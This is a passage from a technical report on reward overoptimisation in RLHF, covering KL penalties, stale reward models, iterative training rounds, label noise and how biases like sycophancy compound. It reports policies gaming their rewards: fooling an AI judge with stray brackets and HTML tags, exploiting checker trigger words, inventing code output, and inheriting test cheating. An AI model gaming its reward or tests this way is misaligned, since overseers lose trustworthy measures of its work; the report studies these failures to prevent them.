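Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly in line with

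√(min(log M, K))

The proof assumes that the true quality of each answer is a random draw from a normal distribution. The best of M draws lies about √(2 log M) standard deviations above the mean, so even perfect use of the labels can't find a much better answer. Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant, moving the policy further doesn't help, because the labels contain no more information about which answers are good. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in labels.

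To test the part about labels, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score each reward model could reach. For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the broader finding that returns diminish sharply. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

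These experiments chose or reweighted completions from a fixed model instead of training a policy. They also added comparisons by adding prompts, so some of the gain may come from covering more topics. The advice on K comes from the theory. Reinforcement learning also uses up nats faster than best-of-n. A developer can use the rule to decide how much to loosen the limit when more labels arrive, but not to set the initial limit.

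### When a KL penalty helps

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The penalty raised the policy's score from the small reward model at a given KL distance, with no measurable gain in quality, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge. The penalty limits how far a faulty reward can take the policy but doesn't correct the reward.

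Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models on chat and school mathematics, and tuned the strength of each method separately. Their results suggest that the penalty's usefulness depends on how easy the reward is to exploit.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, learned reward model (3B policy, win rate) | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
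| Mathematics, AI judge (1.5B policy, accuracy) | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, rule-based check (0.5B policy, accuracy) | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

The KL penalty helped with the learned reward model and prevented a severe failure with the AI judge. Without it, policies learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and new HTML tags. With the rule-based check, which is much harder to fool, the penalty mostly slowed down the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, while the 1.5-billion-parameter policy lost only half a point. This is consistent with several developers' decision to drop the KL penalty for tasks with checkable answers.

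Gradient regularisation, the method in the last column, penalises the policy for the steepness of the reward instead of for distance from the reference model. If a tiny change in the policy makes the score jump, the reward model is probably wrong there, so training favours regions where the score changes gently. This adds little computation compared with generating the completions. The method did best in all three rows, but the models were small, and GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the chat preferences and judged the chat results. Gradient regularisation could also lead a policy to settle on an error that the reward model makes consistently over a wide region.

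A KL penalty also gives little protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Heavy-tailed means that enormous errors are rare, but their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of garbled text once in 10,000 completions, and the reward model gives it a score of 1,000. Writing it 1% of the time raises the average score by about 10 and adds only 0.04 nats of KL divergence, while the other 99% of completions are no better than before.

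Kwa and colleagues proved that the KL penalty allows real improvement when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. Even after a search for high-scoring strings of tokens, using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. The independence assumption is harder to defend because a bias towards length, for example, is correlated with features that often make answers better. Capping the score is an easy precaution because it removes the extreme values.

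The penalty is also poor at preserving variety. It penalizes the policy much more for writing things the reference model seldom writes than for dropping things the reference model often writes. If the reference model has four equally likely ways to answer a prompt and the policy keeps only one, the KL divergence is log 4, or 1.4 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.14 points of reward, which a slightly higher score for the favoured style can outweigh.

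Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, saw this in mathematics training. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter model from its best point, using different values of the penalty weight β. With β from 0.001 to 0.1, accuracy on a competition test still collapsed, but later. With β at 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. Adding one correct answer from the earlier model to each group of completions kept training stable. The reward came from checking the final answer, so a faulty reward model didn't cause the collapse. A developer who wanted to use this remedy for chat would need another way to decide which old answers to keep.

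### Controls within a run

A published value of β is of little use unless the scale of the reward scores is also known. The exact solution depends on the reward r and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A developer should put the scores on a standard scale, try several values of β in short runs, and have people compare the resulting policies. Some developers instead adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target.

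Early stopping needs saved checkpoints and a measure other than the training score. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies that had gone badly wrong were hard to rescue with further training, so it is safer to return to an earlier checkpoint. Nie and colleagues treat a very high win rate on the reward model as a warning. After version 12 failed in live tests, they decided that the reward model should score the new version's replies above the old one's in less than 65% of cases, and ideally in about 60%. Those figures suit their product and reward model, so another team would have to find its own.

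Penalties work well for faults that a program can detect. CharacterFlywheel's model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the token limit. Nie and colleagues used token counts to find the prompts that triggered this, added a penalty for long replies, and excluded the end-of-reply token from the DPO and online DPO losses. Together these changes cut the rate of endless replies in live traffic by 57.8%. Penalizing all long replies would discourage good ones too, so it is better to penalize only lengths that useful replies seldom reach.

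Using several rewards helps if they make different mistakes. In the three-answer example, suppose a second reward model correctly scores the wrong answer −1 and agrees with the first model on the other two. Averaging the two models lowers the wrong answer's score from 3 to 1, and at β = 0.5 the mean true value rises from −0.26 to 0.72.

### Signs of trouble

The clearest sign of overoptimisation is a reward model score that keeps rising while people's preference for the new policy falls. To detect this, a developer needs raters to compare saved checkpoints with the starting model on prompts outside the training set. A second reward model, not used to train the policy, can make these comparisons more often and for less money, but it may have the same errors as the first.

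Ackermann and colleagues found that, in a run with an AI judge and no restraint, the size of the policy's gradient increased as the policy began to exploit the judge. This warning sign can be monitored without labels. A sudden rise is a good reason to read some completions straight away, though a steady gradient doesn't prove the policy is sound.

An average score can hide losses on some kinds of input. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without any restraint. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest questions but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. These changes are small, but a chat model could similarly keep improving at common requests while getting worse at unusual ones.

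Repeated phrases and lost variety are easier to find by comparing many completions, since each may look fine by itself. Counting stock phrases, as Nie and colleagues do, catches the repetition. To check variety, a developer can sample ten completions of the same prompt at each checkpoint, using a fixed temperature, and measure how similar they are. If they become more alike while the reward score rises, the policy may have settled on one style that the reward model scores highly.

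## Running the next round

At the end of a round, the developer has a new policy and an out-of-date reward model. The reward model was trained on earlier policies' completions, and the new policy writes different ones. For the moon-landing prompt, the early completions might differ mainly in how difficult their words are, so the reward model learns from the labels to prefer simple words. After a round of training, nearly every completion uses simple words and the good ones stand out by being accurate, but the old labels contain little evidence about accuracy.

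In a second round, developers collect labels on the new policy's completions and retrain the reward model and the policy. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, most RLHF pipelines in 2025 still collected preference data once and kept the reward model fixed.

### How quickly a reward model goes stale

The drop in CharacterFlywheel's reward model accuracy between September and October comes from a longer test. Nie and colleagues trained four reward models over about three months, each on all the labels collected up to its date, and tested every model on every batch. The table shows the share of labels each model matched on stored conversations.

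| Newest labels in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model matched only 56–62% of the labels in the next batch, while its successor, trained on that batch, matched 72–74%. On live chats, the match rate rose from 50–55% to 63–67%. Adding new labels barely reduced accuracy on older batches, and the December model did slightly better on the September pairs than the September model had.

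The September model's accuracy fell by 15 points in the first month and then stayed about the same. If the policy's gradual drift were the only cause, accuracy should have kept falling. Part of the drop may come from what pairs in the same batch share, such as characters, topics or raters. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models were more sensitive to unfamiliar completions than to unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the policy's new style matters too.

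The reward model's accuracy can also fall as the policy improves, because more pairs contain two good answers and are harder to compare. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched 80.7% of labels when raters had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Anthropic's final reward model in 2022 was trained on labels from every generation of models, yet its accuracy fell from 74% on the earliest models' answers to 67% on the newest models' answers.

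Retraining helps separate the two causes. If accuracy on the new pairs recovers after the reward model trains on similar pairs, as it did at Meta, the model was stale. If accuracy stays low, the pairs are probably close calls or the labels are noisy.

Even unlimited labels on the old policy's completions wouldn't solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the approximation that works best on the completions in its data. A different approximation would usually work better on the new policy's completions.

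### Three choices and a four-round experiment

Before each new round, a developer has to decide which labels to keep, which reward models to use, and which weights the policy should start from. Wolf and colleagues compared the main options in the most systematic study of these choices so far.

They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the policy wrote two completions to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. They trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in most experiments, on those labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran nearly every setup with eight random seeds and used the gold model to score the policies' answers to 2,000 new prompts.

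They compared keeping all the labels, keeping only those from the latest round, and drawing a fixed number from all rounds. Keeping all the labels clearly worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats from the starting model. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest labels alone.

This suggests that the number of labels mattered more than having some from every round. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the accumulated labels had 4,000 pairs, and the others had 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so extra labels were probably unusually valuable here. A team that collects 100,000 labels a round may gain less from keeping the old ones.

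New completions can help even when the number of labels stays the same. Anthropic trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from its early models, and another using the same number split evenly between early models, best-of-n samples and policies from later rounds. Raters preferred the second policy.

For the reward model, Wolf and colleagues compared using the newest one, averaging the scores of all the models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into one model. Combining reward models added little at 70 million parameters, but at 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved a lot. By the fourth round, these two methods came close to the result from keeping all the labels. Both require running every old reward model during training, so keeping the labels is simpler.

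The third choice had the most dramatic failures. Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable option. When policies instead continued from the previous round's final weights, they overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A compromise started each round from

(1 − η) × the last round's starting weights + η × the last round's final weights

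where η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the last round's training to keep. These policies improved steadily, but they didn't fully catch up with the restarted ones, and the method couldn't rescue the runs that had gone most badly wrong. It worked better with the larger reward model.

When all labels were kept and the policy was restarted, each round brought the reward model's scores closer to the gold scores. The gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

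Such a loop is not guaranteed to settle. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if training a policy on it, and then retraining it on that policy's completions, produces the same reward model. By a known theorem, repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model under certain conditions. One condition is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's completions, which reinforcement learning generally violates.

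This is because, in the exact solution for the policy, if retraining changes the gap between two completions' scores by 0.2, their relative probability changes by a factor of 1.2 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.1. A stronger KL penalty should therefore make the policy change less from one round to the next, though each round will also achieve less.

### What the experiment leaves out

The policy and reward models were tiny by current standards. The β of 0.0001 was also so low that a KL divergence of 200 nats from the starting point reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. The policies that continued from the previous round had therefore trained with almost no KL penalty, so the result is weaker evidence about continuing from a policy that has not degraded.

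The simulated rater is a more important limitation. Unlike human raters, it made no errors from fatigue or misreading, its standards didn't change, and it had no bias that the gold score didn't share. Old labels were therefore as correct as new ones, which is the best possible case for keeping them all. The experiment doesn't test whether more rounds correct errors in human feedback or reinforce them. It also used the same set of prompts in every round, whereas the prompts sent to a live product change over time.

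### Restarting or continuing in practice

Developers who have described their loops mostly chose the options that did best in the experiment, often before it took place.

| Pipeline | Labels for the reward model | Where each new policy starts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Old and new together | The supervised model | About once a week |
| *Llama 2* | Old and new, plus public datasets | The base model | New labels every week, five versions in all |
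| CharacterFlywheel | Everything up to that date | Llama 3.1 70B | About once a month |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds in which Meta trained the reward model on all the available preference data but used only the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense because a reward model benefits from seeing a wide range of good and bad answers, while DPO trains the policy directly and should focus on mistakes the policy still makes.

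For CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues start each version with supervised fine-tuning of the Llama 3.1 checkpoint, not the previous version's weights. Progress carries over through the reward model and the training data, which includes the best replies from recent models. They also mix in Llama 3.1's own fine-tuning data to protect general abilities, but version 7 still scored only 50.5% on a mathematics test where the Llama model scored 68.0%.

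Restarting doesn't prevent forgetting if the training data is too narrow. Up to the third version of Llama 2, Meta trained each version only on the best answers from the one before it. The third version was better overall but worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added top answers from all earlier versions, and *Llama 2* reports considerable improvement but gives no figures. So old answers can be worth keeping to train the policy as well as the reward model.

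Small open projects often can't afford new human labels each round. *Rufus-Air*, for example, used a ready-made reward model that hadn't been trained on its policy's completions.

Continuing from the previous policy can work if it hasn't gone too far. Ackermann and colleagues train until the policy stops improving, retrain the reward model, and then carry on from the same policy. They need no new labels, because they give more weight to old pairs that the new policy would be more likely to write. For a preferred completion w and a rejected completion l, the weight is

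(π(w) × π(l)) / (π₀(w) × π₀(l))

where π is the current policy's probability and π₀ the starting model's. If both completions have become twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much.

They also measure KL divergence from the latest policy instead of the original model. With three stages, a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate on summaries, as scored by a gold reward model, rose to 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. The gains on chat were smaller, about three percentage points.

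Most of the benefit may have come from moving the reference point. In a separate test with one run per method, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%. Adding the reweighted reward model gave 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The reweighting was also mild, because raw weights vary enormously for long texts and Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that had become 10,000 times less likely would still count about 99% as much as it did before.

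Moving the reference lets the policy keep improving, but the penalty then limits only the latest stage, and the total distance from the starting model can keep growing. CharacterFlywheel does a milder version of this within each run by using a moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints as the reference. Restarting from the starting model each round is a sensible default. A developer who continues training instead to save computation should do so only from a checkpoint that people preferred to the starting model, and should still track the distance from that model.

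Sampling for the next batch of labels may need adjusting too, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike. Anthropic used several policy snapshots at once to keep the comparisons varied. Meta found that the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers from Llama 2's tuned model had risen to between 1.2 and 1.3, and recommended readjusting the temperature as training progressed.

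### How often to refresh

More frequent rounds keep the reward model closer to the policy. Asghari and colleagues tested a pipeline that retrained both models after every 25,600 labels, starting from the initial weights and using all the labels so far. They report that shorter periods between retraining give better policies, but that the amount of computation soon becomes a burden.

The cost of training the reward model grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. With K equal batches of labels, the first round trains on one batch, the second on two and so on, for a total of

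1 + 2 + … + K = K(K + 1)/2

With 200,000 labels, a round every 25,600 means about eight rounds. Retraining on all the labels collected so far in each round takes 36 batches of training in total, compared with eight to train once on everything. Refreshing twice as often means 16 rounds and 136 batches of half the size, equal to 68 of the original ones. Every restart also repeats policy training, which adds to this total.

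Asghari and colleagues avoided the restarts by updating both models after every 64 labels. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse after a while. The fix was a small constant, ε, added to the training signal:

predicted chance that this completion wins − 1/2 + ε

If the reward model gives one completion a 70% chance of winning, the signals without ε are 0.2 for that completion and −0.2 for the other. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become 0.25 and −0.15. A plausible reason this helps is that lowering a bad answer's probability, unlike raising a good answer's, doesn't determine which answers become more likely.

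Updating this often is practical with a simulated rater, which answers immediately. Human raters work in batches, and somebody has to check their labels before training, so a weekly or monthly schedule is more realistic. The evidence isn't good enough to say which of the two is better for a given product. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on completions from the latest policy, and recommends collecting new labels before each round of tuning.

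Retraining the reward model too often can also do harm. Ackermann and colleagues got their best results by retraining it after every 100,000 training samples, and did worse with 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect the cause was PPO's value model, which they reset at each retraining and which gave poor estimates until it had relearned. GRPO has no value model, so it wouldn't have this problem.

A developer can decide when to run the next round by measuring how far the reward model's accuracy has fallen. Labelling 200 new pairs of responses from the current policy gives an estimate to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to detect a fall like CharacterFlywheel's from 72% to 57%. A large change in the policy is a reason to check early.

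Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) update the reward model without new human labels in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*. They assume that the newly trained policy's answer to a prompt is better than the old policy's, and train the reward model on those pairs. With 8-billion-parameter models, the policy won 54.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test judged by GPT-4, after correction for length, compared with 47.2% for three rounds of DPO without such updates.

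The assumption that the new policy's answers are better fails if the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, because its worse answers then become examples of good ones. Shi and colleagues choose the checkpoint that most often beats the old policy, stop if none improves enough, and discard pairs in which the new answer scores much lower than the old one. All three checks use the current reward model, so they can miss the faults that the policy has learned to exploit. People should check a sample of the pairs before the reward model trains on them.

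### When the guidelines change

Old labels are useful only if they still describe what the developer wants. Suppose a team has 90,000 old pairs in which one reply uses more emojis, and raters preferred that reply 60% of the time. The team then tells raters to mark down needless emojis, and in 10,000 new pairs they prefer the reply with more emojis only 40% of the time.

That reply wins 58% of the comparisons in the two sets combined. If the pairs are otherwise similar, a reward model trained on all of them will score it about 0.32 higher, whereas one trained on the new labels alone would score it about 0.41 lower. Even counting each new label nine times would only bring the combined preference to zero.

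Most of what a model can learn about clarity or relevance from the 90,000 old labels may still apply, so discarding them all would be wasteful. A developer can first have raters judge a few hundred old pairs again under the new guidelines, then compare the new labels with the old ones. Raters sometimes disagree even when they follow the same guidelines, so the developer also needs a second sample relabelled under the old guidelines to measure how often that happens. If the extra disagreement under the new guidelines occurs mostly in pairs whose responses contain different numbers of emojis, the developer can relabel or drop those pairs and keep the rest.

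Labels can also become wrong even if the guidelines don't change. For example, Spain's latest European championship made the old total out of date. Storing the date with each label, as well as the guideline version, makes such cases easier to find.

Old test sets need the same treatment. Stable accuracy on CharacterFlywheel's earlier batches was a good sign only because the guidelines had barely changed. After a deliberate change, the developer should expect accuracy on the affected pairs to fall, because a reward model that still matches all the old labels hasn't learned the new rule.

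## How errors pass through the loop

Mistakes in the labels reach the policy through the reward model, and then reach the next round through the policy's answers. Some fade along the way and others grow, depending largely on whether they follow a pattern.

### A flipped label and a taste for length

Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but a software fault flips 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

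0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The Bradley–Terry gap between the two scores falls from log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. A still scores higher, and with enough labels it would at any flip rate below 50%. But with β at 0.5, training now multiplies the policy's odds of A over B by about 8 instead of 81.

Lowering β makes up for some of this, but flips shrink the gaps proportionally more for clear preferences than for slight ones. At 20% flips, a 60% preference keeps 59% of its gap, while a 99% preference keeps only 29%. Flips at that rate also move each preference to 60% of its original distance from an even split, so a developer needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels to measure a slight preference equally well.

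Real labeling errors are less evenly spread than this. Pan and colleagues point out that labelers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. If 35% of labels are wrong on a difficult subject and 5% on an easy one, a true 90% preference becomes a reward gap of 0.49 on the first and 1.82 on the second. The policy will learn the easy subject much faster, even though people's real preferences are equally strong on both.

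Now suppose nobody flips any labels, but raters add half a point for every extra 100 words. An answer that is one point better than its rival and 50 words longer leads by 1.25, so it wins 78% of the time instead of 73%. The bias does no harm here, but an answer that is one point worse and 400 words longer leads by 1 point and wins 73% of the time.

The labelled pairs may contain few answers like that. If differences in quality and length are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of one point and 50 words, the bias reverses the order of only 8% of pairs. Held-out accuracy won't reveal these errors, because the same raters labelled the test set. Reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for writing longer answers. Once the standard deviation of length differences reaches 400 words, the same bias reverses 35% of pairs.

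### What happens when researchers flip labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the winner and loser in a random share of HH-RLHF's pairs and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. The average gap between the winner's and loser's scores was more sensitive. For a model with 86 million parameters, it halved when about 16% of the pairs were swapped, and for one with 2 billion, when about 33% were. The calculation above predicts halving at 19% for a 90% preference and 25% for a nearly even one, so these results are roughly what the Bradley–Terry model implies.

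*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience. Replacing half the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. An arbitrary label is right about half the time, so this is closer to flipping a quarter of the labels than to flipping half.

Random label errors become systematic once a reward model learns from them. The model gives the same completion the same score every time, so the policy can find and repeatedly exploit any error in its scoring. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with 50% of labels swapped, which left the labels with no information. When the model trained on these swapped labels picked the best of up to 64 answers, its scores for the chosen answers rose with the number of candidates, but scores from a reward model trained on the original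 labels did not improve.

The damage also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu argues that close pairs contribute more to what a reward model learns. People are also least sure about close pairs, so an average error rate may understate the damage.

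Raters may not notice if software records their choices wrongly. Wu showed 50 people the answer they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to explain it. They missed the swap in 91% of trials. UltraFeedback once had a scoring bug, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by reading the data, months after release. A simple precaution is to send a few pairs with obvious winners through the whole labelling system and check what it stores.

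### Does policy training tolerate noisy rewards?

The clearest experiments use tasks with checkable answers, where researchers can add errors to a correct checker and still measure the truth. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right answers with probability b. Right answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

When both error rates are 20%, J is 0.6. Flipping 20% of preference labels also shrinks a slight preference to 0.6 of its size. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones.

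Policies can often learn even when many rewards are wrong, if the errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also finds that a noisy but informative reward mainly slows learning.

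This tolerance varies between models and training setups. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed number of steps or a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting bad answers does more damage than rejecting good ones, even at the same J.

Systematic errors can have very different results. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums with decimals, using checkers with different built-in faults.

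| Fault in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Slow start, then improvement as the models found ways around the language test |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
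| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

With a correct checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. The two trigger words had different effects because a model that wrote "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly, while one that wrote "python" produced code it couldn't run and then made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by calculating how far the true reward of answers containing a phrase was above or below average. Rewarding a common phrase that went with bad answers caused collapse. If such a phrase was rare, it tended to disappear before the policy could exploit it. When the rewarded phrase went with good answers, it spread, and accuracy levelled off because nearly every answer then earned full reward.

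The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models did. In the test with near misses, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct answer. The checker then made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because they learned to err on that side.

Using a correct checker once every 10 steps turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger phrase and learned to combine it with correct work.

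AI judges have natural faults of this kind. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a judge that gave credit for generic openings. Eventually, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps.

Wrong labels are also harmful when they match mistakes the policy already makes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked supposedly wrong mathematics answers that had seemed to train a model almost as well as correct ones. They found that at least 16% of the answers were right. After they removed these, training on the rest gave 9% lower accuracy on the main test than training on clean data, and did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box.

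The wrong answers had come from the model being trained, so it could earn reward by repeating its own errors. Its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data. Zhu and Kang corrected a sample of 600 database queries, 62% of which contained human mistakes. Training on the uncorrected sample lowered accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1%. Five modified training algorithms failed to make up for the bad labels in the mathematics data.

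The experiments with patterned errors are a better guide to RLHF than those with random errors, because a reward model's mistakes are repeatable. Zhu and Kang's result is also a reason to be careful with an AI judge from the same family as the policy, since the judge may approve the policy's usual mistakes. None of these experiments used a preference reward, whose continuous scores could change how quickly a policy finds a fault in the reward.

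### How a slight bias becomes a habit

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact rule for how training changes a habit, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. The rule applies to one prompt and assumes that training reaches the ideal solution for the chosen β. In this report's notation, it is equivalent to

odds of the habit after training = odds before × m₁ / m₀

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's answers that have the habit, and m₀ is the same average over those that don't.

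If the habit adds b points to an answer's score, m₁/m₀ is exp(b/β). With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.11 triples the odds. Raters with that bias would choose the answer with the habit only 52.7% of the time when the answers were otherwise equal. A developer would need about 1,300 such pairs to distinguish that rate from an even split with 95% confidence, so a bias too small for most audits to find can still change the policy a great deal.

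A habit can even become more common when it lowers the average score. Suppose answers without the habit score 0, while 95% of answers with it score −0.5 and the other 5% score 2. The habit lowers the average score by 0.375. With β at 1, m₁/m₀ is 0.95 and the habit becomes slightly rarer. With β at 0.5, the ratio is 3.1, so the odds of the habit roughly triple, because the few high-scoring answers dominate m₁.

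*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also measures how often public reward models favour agreement. For each question where a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, a model wrote 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on 30–40% of questions. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The model was instructed to agree or correct, so the percentage could differ for replies written without those instructions.

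Under the same theory, the smallest correction that stops the habit from spreading is to subtract β × log(m₁/m₀) from the score of each answer that has it. In the simple case, this amount equals the 0.11 bonus. The habit is hard to detect reliably, since a policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The paper proves that the correction works in theory but doesn't test it in a full training run.

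### From one round to the next

Suppose a habit appears in 1% of the starting model's answers, and each round triples its odds. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the habit appears in 2.9% of answers after one round (3 to 99), 8.3% after two (9 to 99) and 21% after three (27 to 99).

Restarting each round from the original model prevents this compounding if nothing else carries the habit over. But developers often fine-tune the restarted model on the last policy's best answers, which can carry it over. The table assumes that the restarted model copies the habit at the rate found in its fine-tuning data, that the rest of that data shows it at the original rate of 1%, and that the reward still triples the odds of the habit each round.

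| How each round begins | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the last policy | 2.9% | 8.3% | 21% | 45% | Nearly 100% |
| Restart, half the data from the last policy | 2.9% | 5.7% | 9.4% | 14% | 52% |
| Restart, a fifth of the data from the last policy | 2.9% | 4.1% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Restart, no data from the last policy | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

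In this model, the habit becomes common if more than about a third of the data comes from the previous policy, even though the weights start afresh. With a smaller share, it levels off at a low rate. Real pipelines may be worse than the table suggests, because they often choose which old answers to keep using the reward model, which gives higher scores to answers with the habit.

Restarting with clean data still leaves the habit at 2.9%, because the reward triples the habit's odds every time. Getting back to 1% also requires correcting the reward.

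A small amount of bad data can pass on a fault. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models learned from another model's worked solutions, only 1.2% of which cheated on the test. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Keeping only solutions that really worked removed the inherited cheating.

### OpenAI's goblins

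A real habit of this kind passed through several versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why its models started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed especially alarming at the time.

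The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they clustered in responses using one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. This personality, called Nerdy, told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in all others.

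The instructions explained some of this, but the steady growth across versions made OpenAI suspect the training too. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that didn't. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

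OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions without those instructions rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. A policy uses one set of weights for every personality, so a change learned under one prompt can affect answers to others. An audit of Nerdy responses alone would have missed the increase in other responses.

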